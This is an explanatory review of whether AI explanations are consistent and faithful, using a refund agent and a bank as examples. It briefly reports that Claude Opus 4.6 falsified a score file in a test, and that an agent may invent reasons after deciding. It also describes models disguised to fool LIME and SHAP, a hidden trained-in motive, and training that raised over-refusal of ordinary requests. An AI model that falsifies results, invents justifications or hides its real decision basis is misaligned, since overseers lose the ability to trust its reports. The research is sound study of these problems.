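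Later training work has pursued other goals. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to make and explain loan decisions. Expert underwriters and prospective customers preferred its explanations to those of an untuned model for qualities such as clarity and relevance to risk. Such ratings don't measure consistency across runs, because a reader who sees one explanation can't tell whether the model would give a different one on another run.

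### Reason codes

A reason code is an entry on a fixed list, such as "R1: return window closed". Lenders use such lists to give their reasons for refusing credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that US creditors must state the "principal reasons" for a refusal. If they use a scoring system, they must give only reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored, and they may not leave out any principal reason.

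If the refund agent has to choose a code, two wordings of the same reason no longer count as a difference. But it can still choose "late" in one run and "signs of use" in the next. Shergadwala recommends letting ordinary software check everything it can. The shop's order system can compare the return date with the deadline and attach the code for lateness itself, and it will do so every time. The language model then only has to judge matters such as signs of use.

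A model asked for every applicable code doesn't have to choose between several true reasons. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, explained refusals by seven rule-based systems. One model told a family applying for public housing only that they had too many assets, although they also owned a suitable home, which was enough for a refusal by itself.

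Arunkumar V scored how often changing the facts in an explanation could reverse the refusal. When several rules applied, this worked in 92% to 99% of cases for the strongest commercial models and 23% to 70% for the smaller open models. Asking for every rule raised the scores of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points. Three models given the rule system's full list of reasons averaged 95%. The score measures whether an explanation is complete enough to act on. It doesn't measure whether a model gives the same explanation each time, but a model that always lists every reason can't vary which ones it selects.

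Even strong models can miss some reasons. The commercial models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. The shop should therefore generate the list of reasons from its own rules wherever it can, and use the language model to put the list into words.

### Giving the reason before the decision

When an agent writes its reason before its decision, the reason is part of the text from which it produces the decision, so the two are more likely to be connected than if it decides first and then chooses any reason that fits. But the agent may still give a different reason on the next run. In Shergadwala's experiment, the justification came before the verdict, and the word counts still varied. Bolla and colleagues also asked for the reasoning and key factors before the answer, and found very little overlap between the lists.

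Putting the reason first may even make the decisions less consistent. If the agent starts one run with "the return window has closed" and another with "the customer reports a fault", it may refuse the refund in the first run and grant it in the second.

### The risk of set phrases

Each of these remedies could raise consistency by making reasons less informative. Training can favour a stock sentence, a list of codes can include one that fits everything, and an agent that has to give its reason first may begin every answer the same way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations help predict a model's behaviour, but stock sentences would remove the information that makes them useful for this.

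Shergadwala's results give this worry some support. The justifications were fairly consistent when a general statement was enough, such as that the output was in a valid data format (88% for the reviews and 95% for the career statements). They were much less consistent when the models had to pick out words to show that a career statement was action-oriented (35%). But the most consistent justifications were specific ones that quoted a required phrase (99%). Reasons can therefore be both consistent and specific when the evidence is a definite item in the case.

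For the refund agent, a late return is such a case, because the order record contains the date. Signs of use are harder to establish, so a stock phrase is more likely for them. The tester can check for a stock phrase by replacing photographs of a worn item with ones of an unused item that is missing a part. If the agent still refuses and writes "the item does not meet our return conditions", the phrase is consistent only because it doesn't depend on what is wrong with the item.

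## Whether a repeated explanation is a true one

A refund agent that writes "in line with policy" under every decision scores 1.0 on repeat consistency. The phrase tells customers nothing, and the shop can't learn from it why the agent refused one request and granted the next. Still, a reason that never changes seems more trustworthy than one that does. Getting from "the agent always gives this reason" to "people can rely on this reason" takes three premises:

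1. An explanation that comes back on every repeat isn't due to chance, so something in the case or the system determines it.
2. Whatever determines the explanation also produced the action.
3. Someone who knows what produced an action can predict how the system will treat other cases.

Repeating a case with different random seeds can show that an explanation isn't due to chance, but not where it comes from. The agent may have picked up a stock phrase from its instructions, or the explanation method may produce a stable pattern of its own. For example, SHAP with K-Means background rows gave steady attributions that often differed from those based on all the training data. The weakest point in arguing that a repeated explanation is true is the assumption that the explanation and the action share a source, and checking that takes other kinds of test.

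### Cases that share an explanation

If an explanation gives the actual cause of an action, another case with the same explanation should receive the same action. This is the converse condition, which is weaker than Honegger's separability.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, measure how far a system meets this condition. Let *f*(*x*) be the output for case *x*, *e*(*x*) its explanation, and *x*′ another case drawn at random from those the system meets in practice. Their score for *x* is:

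consistency(*x*) = Pr(*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *e*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*))

This is the probability that another case with the same explanation has the same output. The score for the whole system is the average of this probability over all cases. Despite its name, the measure doesn't involve repeating a case.

Suppose the agent grants 100 refunds and refuses 100, and explains every decision as "in line with policy". Its score is 0.5, because only half of the cases with the same explanation had the same outcome. Someone who saw only the explanation could not guess the outcome better than chance. But the score also depends on the mix of decisions. If the agent refused 900 requests and granted 100, the same phrase would score 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A tester should therefore compare an agent's score with the score a single stock phrase would get on the same cases.

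Dasgupta and colleagues also define a complementary measure, which includes cases that received a different explanation:

sufficiency(*x*) = Pr(*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *e*(*x*) is true of *x*′)

For example, the agent might refuse refunds for 40 opened items, giving the explanation "the box was open", and refund 10 other opened items because they were faulty. That explanation has a consistency of 1.0, since every case with it ended in a refusal. Its sufficiency is 40/50 = 0.8, because the agent refunded 10 of the 50 opened items.

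Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP has perfect consistency. Its attributions add up to the model's output minus a constant, which is the average output for the background rows, so two applicants with identical attributions must have the same output. But the proof uses only the total of the attributions, so it would still hold if the method wrongly moved half the weight from an applicant's savings to the size of the loan. The proof also assumes that the constant stays the same, which may not be true if SHAP draws new background rows for each applicant.

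LIME has no such guarantee. Dasgupta and colleagues give a counterexample, a model with two features that outputs 1 if both have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The points (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) get different outputs, but LIME gives both the same explanation, in which the second feature has an importance of 0.44 and the first has none. Near each point, a positive second feature favours the model's output at that point. But a linear model fitted near either point misses the first feature, whose sign determines whether that output is 1 or 0.

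### How many cases the estimate needs

To estimate consistency from records, a tester compares each case with the others that share its explanation. An explanation that occurs only once has nothing to compare with, and the estimator counts it as zero. The number of cases needed therefore grows with the number of different explanations. For *n* cases, if *p*(*π*) is the share of cases that receive explanation *π*, the mean squared error is at most:

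4/*n* + (Σ *p*(*π*) exp(−(*n* − 1)*p*(*π*)))²

For an agent with ten equally common reason codes, 400 cases bring the mean squared error down to 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1. Dasgupta and colleagues give a simpler rule. To get a mean squared error of *ε*, use (12/*ε*) log(3/*ε*) cases per distinct explanation. That would require about 68,000 cases here, far more than necessary. In one of their experiments, the explanations were the 2,048 branches of a decision tree. The true score was 1.0, but the estimate took 4,300 cases to reach 0.9.

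If every explanation is different, no number of cases is enough to estimate the true score. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this with two explanation methods that look identical on any finite sample, although one has a true score of 1 and the other 0.5. Unrounded attributions rarely repeat, so they cause nearly the same problem. On US census data, the estimate for SHAP was 0.02, although the true score is 1.0. Rounding the attributions to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95.

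Simplifying explanations can also remove the guarantee. On a chess dataset, Dasgupta and colleagues kept only the plus or minus sign of each attribution. Only 2% of the resulting explanations were unique, so there were plenty of matching ones to compare, but the estimated score was just 0.33. A bank that tells applicants only which factors counted for and against them therefore can't rely on the proof about SHAP. The refund agent's free-text reasons also have to be sorted into classes before anyone can estimate the score, and the choice of classes will affect the result.

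Even so, the measure detects some bad explanations that would pass a repeat test. On film reviews, a method that always highlighted the first word scored 0.37, while one that highlighted the word with the largest weight in the model scored 0.69. The score also has to be measured on the right population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census records into two groups with different shares of high earners, a different explanation method scored highest in each group.

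### Opposite answers with similar reasoning

A language model rarely repeats its written reasoning word for word, so a tester has to look for nearly identical reasoning that leads to different answers. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones, along with a document that stated a wrong answer. The eight included two models tested both with and without a reasoning trace.

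For the obscure subjects, one prompt showed the model its own earlier answer and then presented the document as a source the user had found. Another prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, the same model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" and compared the two pieces of reasoning in each case.

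| Pairs of reasoning texts from the same model | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same question, same answer | 0.817 |
| Same question, opposite answers | 0.784 |
| Different questions | 0.140 |

In one case, the document called Tsutomu Seki a politician. Under both prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. Under one prompt it then suggested that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician, and under the other it rejected the document's claim.

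GPT-4o's reasoning under the two prompts was clearly less similar when its answer changed, by 0.132 on average. The reasoning cited definite facts under one prompt and disclaimed knowledge under the other. No other model showed a reliable difference, but each had only 3 to 13 pairs with opposite answers.

These results are weaker evidence against the models than they first appear. If a model follows a document because it gives the document more weight than its own memory, the phrase explaining this would be the kind that Jeripity Venkata removed. Cosine similarity is also poor at detecting a changed key fact. And the two prompts were not exact repeats, because they contained different instructions, which may have changed the answer.

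The study does show that much of a model's reasoning can be background that fits either answer. A refund agent might list the order date, the photographs and the customer's complaint in every run, then refuse in one and pay in the next. A tester should therefore compare the sentences that connect these facts to the decision rather than the whole text. Comparing reasoning traces may also help, because they differed more between opposite answers than the reasoning shown to the user did. In the three models that exposed a trace, the similarity between opposite answers was 0.709 for the traces and 0.787 for the reasoning shown to the user, though Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for most of that gap.

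### Explanations that ignore the model

A tester can also keep the case the same and change the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this with methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a neural network. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly did.

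The methods that failed could still look convincing because they picked out the outlines of objects. An edge detector, which finds outlines without using any model, produced very similar pictures. Guided Backpropagation has no random step, so it would give the same map every time it was run on the same model and image. In this case, the explanation depends mostly on the image, even though the model's answer also depends on its weights.

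Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but not learn from. Some methods still produced maps that an analyst could have mistaken for legitimate explanations.

Later researchers have pointed out limits to the test. Integrated Gradients, another method, seems to fail if the comparison ignores the signs of the attributions, but passes if it includes them. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues more generally that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model. Nauta and colleagues call sensitivity to the model's weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, so a method that passes can still give incorrect explanations.

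The same idea has exposed problems with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can name. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from networks with random weights could score about as well for interpretability as those from trained networks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) instead fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

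A shop can't randomise the weights of a model it rents, but it can change the return policy its agent applies. Suppose the agent refuses to take back an opened item after 40 days because the 30-day return window has closed. The tester then extends the window to 60 days and adds a rule against returning opened items. The agent should still refuse, but now because the item was opened. If it still cites the return window, its explanation doesn't come from the policy it is supposed to apply.

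### Models built to look harmless

A company could also separate the explanation from the action on purpose. The altered copies of a case on which LIME and SHAP run a model often look unlike real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to recognise the copies and used it to build models of this form:

*m*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like a real case, and *ψ*(*x*) otherwise

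Here *f* is a biased model and *ψ* is a harmless one. In a loan example, *f* used only gender, while *ψ* used loan payments as a share of income. For most applicants, LIME and SHAP ranked this share as the main factor. The disguise worked against both methods, though less well against SHAP.

A repeat test wouldn't reveal the deception, because each new set of altered copies triggers the harmless model again. SHAP's score on the converse condition wouldn't reveal it either, because its attributions still add up to the output. Slack and colleagues thus show that an explanation can be stable, meet the converse condition and still hide the only feature that mattered.

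*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, AXE, that does catch this disguise. AXE takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases most similar in those features to the one being explained, and tests whether the model's outputs for them predict its output for that case. If the model decides by gender alone, applicants with similar loan payments will often get different outcomes, so a false explanation that cites loan payments scores badly. AXE never runs the model on altered copies of the cases, and it detected the disguised explanations every time.

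AXE resembles Dasgupta and colleagues' sufficiency and has the same weakness as any test based on prediction. If a postcode closely tracks race, an explanation that names the postcode will predict the outputs almost as well as one that names race. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also describes a proof that, for any explanation method that meets certain natural conditions, someone can construct data and a model on which the method can't distinguish fair from unfair. Audits are still useful, but no method that explains a model from the outside can guarantee to expose every unfair model.

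### How well self-explanations predict behaviour

Explanations can fail in all these ways and still be informative on average. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests this by checking whether a model's explanation of one case helps an observer predict what the model will do in another. This test bears directly on the last step of the argument, which goes from knowing why a system acted to knowing how it will treat other cases.

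The researchers gave 18 models records from seven public datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For example, a model had to say whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar record, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar records came from the same datasets and differed in at most two features, so they were realistic. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

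NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 30%.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with an NSG of 11% to 37%. Accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The gain was largest for diabetes (43%) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6%).

Most of this gain came from having any sensible explanation of the answer, even one written by another model. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the NSG was only 1.7 to 4.3 points lower. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. A model's own explanation therefore seems to contain some information about the model that another model's explanation lacks.

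Some explanations made predictions worse. The explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 15% of cases with the smallest model and 6% to 9% with the leading ones. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. GPT-5.2 might well state this general-sounding principle every time it was given the original dilemma, so the swapped version was needed to show that the principle didn't decide its choice.

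The study therefore gives a shop some reason to read its agent's explanations. The researchers didn't measure whether explanations that stayed the same between runs were better predictors than those that changed, so the study gives no reason to prefer the ones that repeat.

### Training explanations and behaviour to agree

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between explanations and behaviour as a training signal. The model describes in one conversation how it handles a type of request, and responds to a request of that type in another. A scoring system then checks whether the description fits the response. Reinforcement learning can change the description to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the description, or both.

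In their simplest experiment, a language model learned to generate flips from 100 imaginary named coins, each with its own probability of heads. It could imitate coins whose probabilities it had never seen written down but was poor at stating those probabilities. The researchers then trained it to state probabilities that matched its own flips. On coins left out of this training, the fit between the stated probability and the share of heads in the model's flips rose from an *R*² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match.

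They also trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe which user requests it would refuse. Another model used each description to write requests that Llama would refuse if the description were accurate. Llama refused 36% of these requests before the training and 92% afterwards. Training Llama's behaviour instead of its descriptions cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%, but it also raised refusals of ordinary requests from 1% to 10%.

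Without safeguards, the training often produced a model whose stated principle in every situation was "be safe". The reward for agreement had created another "in line with policy" agent. Pres and colleagues prevented this partly by requiring each description to include what the model would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. They also used judges with different ethical outlooks, who would tend to disagree about whether a response fitted a vague rule.

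A specific rule can also fail to address the request. One user asked for a company policy that gave an AI assistant final control over which projects to prioritise. Before training, Llama wrote the policy, and the judges thought this broke its stated rule on such requests. After training on explanations, it still wrote the policy, but its rule mentioned only unrelated harms, such as instructions for hacking credit card systems. The agreement score rose from 0 to 1. Part of the rise from 36% to 92% may have the same cause, since a model can easily follow a rule that covers only extreme requests.

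There is better evidence that the descriptions became informative. On 400 requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless, chosen without reference to the new rules, the NSG rose from −0.09 to 0.81. The trained rules were often narrower than a safety team would want, but they described what the model did.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) apply a similar idea to reasoning traces. They rewarded traces that let another model predict how the answer would change if, for example, the prompt no longer mentioned a professor's opinion. The score for detecting such influences rose by 35 points, but predictions on more general variations improved by only 2 points, and the benefit did not extend to hints that argued against an answer rather than for one. Such training seems to work best on the kinds of influence it covers, so a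 shop would have to test its agent on other kinds.

### True reasons that vary between runs

Giving the same explanation every time doesn't make it true, and consistency may not be necessary for truth either. Schuster and Boge argue that consistency is at least a precondition for trust, because explanations that vary unpredictably can't be reliable. They are writing about methods such as SHAP and LIME, and their argument is sound for a model that computes a fixed score. Such a model produces the refusal by the same calculation every time, so if two runs of SHAP give different values for the same quantity, at least one is wrong.

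The refund agent may refuse for different reasons in different runs. Suppose a return is both late and worn. In 60% of runs, the agent checks the date first, finds that the return is late and refuses without checking further. In the other 40%, it looks at the photographs first and refuses because of the wear. If it reports its reason truthfully each time, its expected agreement score is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. An agent that worked the same way but always cited lateness would score 1.0, even though 40% of its explanations would be false.

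*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* makes the related point that if a model's answers vary at random, no explanation can make them fully predictable, even if each explanation is true of its own run. To estimate this effect, the researchers ran two models many times. An observer who always knew the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual NSG was about 35% for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

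If an agent's reasons change between runs, the shop using it should test whether they are all true. It can save each run just before the decision, change the return date in the saved text and let the agent finish. If the stated reasons are true, this should reverse many of the refusals that cite lateness and few of those that cite wear. The shop needs to continue each saved run several times, since the decision may also vary by chance.

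Even if each explanation correctly states why the agent refused the return in that run, it leaves out the other ground for refusing. Training the agent to say "late" every time would raise its consistency score but make some of its explanations false. The shop should instead make the agent check both the date and the item's condition in every case and report both results. Its explanations would then be consistent because it would be making its decisions in a consistent way.

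## What "an explanation for every action" requires

An agent can leave most of its actions unexplained even if every explanation it gives is true. Explanation coverage is the share of in-scope actions that the agent explains, so the shop has to define what counts as one action before measuring coverage.

### Counting the actions in one refund

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a kettle. The refund agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy and asks the customer for a photograph. It sends the photograph to a second agent, which checks items for wear. The refund agent gets no answer, so it sends the photograph again, and the second agent reports no wear. The refund agent then tries to pay the refund, gets an error, and succeeds on the second attempt. It tells the customer it granted the refund because the kettle came back unused and on time.

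The table shows four ways to count these actions, assuming the agent writes 900 tokens and runs on a model with 36 layers (the successive stages of calculation behind each token).

| Unit | What the shop counts | Actions | Coverage if only the decision has a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The decision to refund | 1 | 100% |
| Message | The request for a photograph and the news of the refund | 2 | 50% |
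| Tool call | Two look-ups, two photograph checks and two payment attempts | 6 | 17% |
| Internal step | 36 layers for each of 900 tokens | 32,400 | 0.003% |

The best unit depends on who will use the explanations. The customer wants a reason for the decision, while an auditor who suspects a double payment needs to know about both payment attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting "policy-relevant actions", such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents, but not the model's internal states. This suits a shop, whose rules are about money and customer data.

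However, Nian and colleagues describe what an auditor needs to find on record, and not every recorded action needs its own reason. The agent always looks up the order for the same reason, so the shop could record every tool call but require a reason only when the agent pays or withholds money, changes a record or makes a promise to a customer.

A claim about "every action" also has to state its limits. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) takes an invented firm's claim that "a person approves every external email" and rewrites it so that an auditor can check it. The new version leaves out more than most readers of the original would guess. It covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under one version of one policy, and it lets a person approve several documents for the same recipient at once.

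### Actions that are easy to leave out

A refusal involves no payment, so it doesn't appear in the payment ledger. If the shop counted only ledger entries, it would leave out the customers most likely to want a reason.

A retry can usually share the first attempt's reason, as with the kettle payment, but it needs its own if the agent changed something in between. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent then sends a modified version with a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy from the start or was trying to get round the check.

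A delegated step needs its own explanation when the other agent makes the judgement that decides the case. If the second agent had reported wear, the refund agent would have refused the refund and given the reason "the item shows signs of use". That would accurately explain its own decision, but a customer who disputed it would need to know what the second agent saw in the photograph. The shop should store the second agent's reason under the same order number.

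Decisions not to act are the hardest to count, because there is always an endless number of things the agent isn't doing. The shop can count them if it ties each one to an event that calls for a decision, such as a refund request. If the agent closes a request without deciding, or leaves it unanswered past a deadline, the shop can count that as a refusal with no reason given. If the policy says the agent must consider passing cases with expensive items to a person, then keeping such a case is also a decision.

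### Four strengths of the requirement

Once the shop has a list of in-scope actions, "an explanation for every action" can still mean four things: a record of the action exists, the record includes a reason, the agent can give a reason on request, or the reason is specific to the case. Three poor entries illustrate the differences. In the first, the reason field is empty, and in the second, it contains the stock phrase "decided under our refund policy". In the third, the agent decided without recording why, then later made up a plausible reason because the form required one.

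| Requirement | Empty field | Stock phrase | Reason invented afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record of the action exists | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A reason is attached | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A reason can be produced on request | Passes if the agent answers when asked | Passes | Passes |
| The reason is specific to this case | Fails | Fails | Passes if it cites facts of the case |

The invented reason can pass every test, and it is a realistic risk because a language model will almost always produce a reason when asked. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, the company's own model, adds 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. When researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

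One cause may be that a model can report only part of its own processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) identified a small set of internal patterns that Claude can put into words, which account for less than a tenth of its internal activity. In one experiment, researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude said the language was French when asked to name it, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The pattern that determined its answer about the language therefore did not control which language it wrote in.

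The shop can make invented reasons less likely by requiring the agent to store its reason before it pays or refuses. This stops the agent from tailoring a reason to a later complaint, though the stored reason may still be false. The form should also accept "no reason recorded" as an entry and count it as a gap. Coverage will then appear lower than if a reason were compulsory, but the shop will know which decisions it can't explain.

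### When no available change would reverse the decision

A requirement for full coverage can also be impossible to meet. For example, the bank might promise every refused applicant a counterfactual explanation that describes something they could change to get the loan, but for some applicants no such change exists.

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen even with the most accurate model. In its invented example, a lender knows only whether applicants have applied before and whether they are at least 60. Of the 42 people for whom both are true, 27 failed to repay, so the most accurate model refuses everyone in that group. They can't become younger or undo an earlier application, so they can never get a loan under this model.

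To find such people in real data, Kothari and colleagues list every set of features that an applicant could reach. If *R*(*x*) is that set for applicant *x*, and *f* is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the refusal is fixed when:

*f*(*x*′) = 0 for every *x*′ in *R*(*x*)

They rule out only changes that are impossible or inconsistent for everyone, such as gaining two years of account history without getting two years older. They also sort continuous features such as income into bands to make the list finite. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, repeat the analysis on the same three datasets. The table shows the share of refused applicants whose refusal is fixed.

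| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost (2023) | XGBoost (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 22.2% | 31.3% | 22.3% | 53.1% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% | 11.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 0.2% | 16.5% | 11.5% |

The two papers agree exactly except on XGBoost, where the share for home-equity credit more than doubles. Neither explains the difference, but it probably comes from training the model again. A bank therefore has to check the model it uses. It can also use the check to choose between models, since Kothari and colleagues found the random forest and XGBoost about equally accurate on the home-equity data.

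Many other applicants can reverse the decision only in complicated ways. With logistic regression on the home-equity data, 41% of those refused could succeed by changing one feature, and 37% only by changing two or more at once. Some of the changes are also bizarre. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99% of their available credit whom the model would approve if they reduced that to 66%, but not if they reduced it to 55%. Another, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less.

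A counterfactual method can fail to find a way to reverse a refusal even when one exists. Kothari and colleagues tested DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, on the home-equity data with XGBoost. It found nothing for 42.7% of refused applicants, though about half of those applicants could have reversed the decision. For another 42.1%, it suggested a change that was impossible to make.

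These applicants can still learn why the bank refused them. A feature attribution can correctly list age and past applications as the main factors even when the applicant can't change either. The bank can therefore promise to tell everyone it refuses which factors led to the decision, but it can't promise them all a way to reverse it.

### How much of a model's internal computation people can explain

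An explanation may also be unavailable because the methods for finding it aren't good enough. This is the main obstacle to promising an account of what happened inside a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with an approximation built from 30 million features, many of which represent concepts that people can name, and traced how the features influenced each other. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento.

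Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they called this difficult to quantify. Even the successful cases, they said, captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic, understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work in 2025. A refund case with an order record, a policy and a conversation is far longer than that prompt.

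Tracing has improved since then, but large gaps remain. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a new version on 100 selected prompts with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. On average, about 90% of the influence on each part of the traced computation came from readable parts, and the rest came from errors in the approximation. But only 62% of the influence running all the way from the prompt to the answer avoided those errors, compared with 58% to 59% for three other designs. This figure is lower than 90% because a path has several steps. If 90% is readable at each of five steps, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, is readable throughout. These scores measure how much of the computation passes through features, so they don't show whether people now find the results satisfying more than a quarter of the time.

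Two newer methods produce words directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of Claude to put an internal state into words and another to reconstruct the state from that description. A closer reconstruction indicates a better description. *A global workspace in language models* used the second method, the Jacobian lens, to find the reportable patterns. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the lens measures how a small change in an internal state would affect the words the model might say later, averaged over 1,000 prompts, and then lists the words that the state most favours. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a score file during a test, the lens showed "manipulation".

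Both methods can reveal things that a model doesn't say. In one test, auditors had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. They succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders, and in less than 3% with only other tools. But the autoencoders' descriptions can be wrong, and sometimes mention phrases that never appeared in the text. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means before fully trusting them.

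The new methods return a description of every internal state they read, so a shop that attached one to each refund would have 100% coverage even if the descriptions were wrong. Tracing, by contrast, often leaves a visible gap.

### Declining to explain or declining to act

When a system can't give the promised kind of explanation, the organisation using it must either act without one or not act. Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold explanations from applicants who can't do anything to reverse a refusal, and notify developers or regulators instead. They worry that a list of factors would wrongly suggest to these applicants that changing those factors would help.

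It makes sense to notify the developers, but not to withhold the reasons from the applicant. Cheon and colleagues list other purposes for these explanations, such as revealing discrimination or incorrect data. An applicant who cannot reverse a refusal because of her age has a strong interest in knowing that her age counted. The bank could tell her the main factors and that nothing she can change would have led this model to approve her.

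The alternative is to forbid the system from acting without a reason. The refund agent would pass a case to a person whenever it couldn't record one. Such a check needn't slow the agent much. Nian and colleagues report that checking actions before they happened and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

The rule encourages the agent to invent a reason, since that is the easiest way to finish the task. The shop can limit this by having its order system check the cited facts, such as the return date. The rule can also cause harm by delaying actions. A customer whose request sits in a queue goes without the money, just as if the agent had refused, and a bank that suspects fraud may need to freeze an account at once and work out the reason later.

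The better choice depends on which mistake would be worse. For a cheap item, the shop could pay whenever the agent can't justify a refusal. For an expensive one, it could wait for a person to decide. A bank that can't explain a refusal could have a loan officer review the application from scratch, as long as the officer doesn't just approve the model's answer and write a reason for it.

### What the law requires

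None of the main laws on this subject requires an explanation for every action. They cover only certain decisions or systems, and they differ in how strong an explanation they require.

| Law | What it covers | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit and some unfavourable changes to existing credit | The principal reasons, either with the decision or on request | In force |
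| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, on request | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk AI systems | The ability to record events automatically | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on most high-risk systems listed in Annex III | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | 2 August 2026 in the original Act |

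Regulation B implements a US law against discrimination in lending, and the notices it requires are meant partly to discourage lenders from discriminating. A lender may not explain a refusal with only a stock phrase, such as that the decision followed its internal standards or that the applicant's score was too low. But *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out that the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

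The regulation also doesn't prescribe a single method for choosing the principal reasons, and the choice of method can matter. The same paper gives an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the enquiries instead. Correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would have lowered the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the factors named. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

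In 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty remains. A 2026 rule change removed the "effects test" for discrimination from Regulation B but kept the notice requirement.

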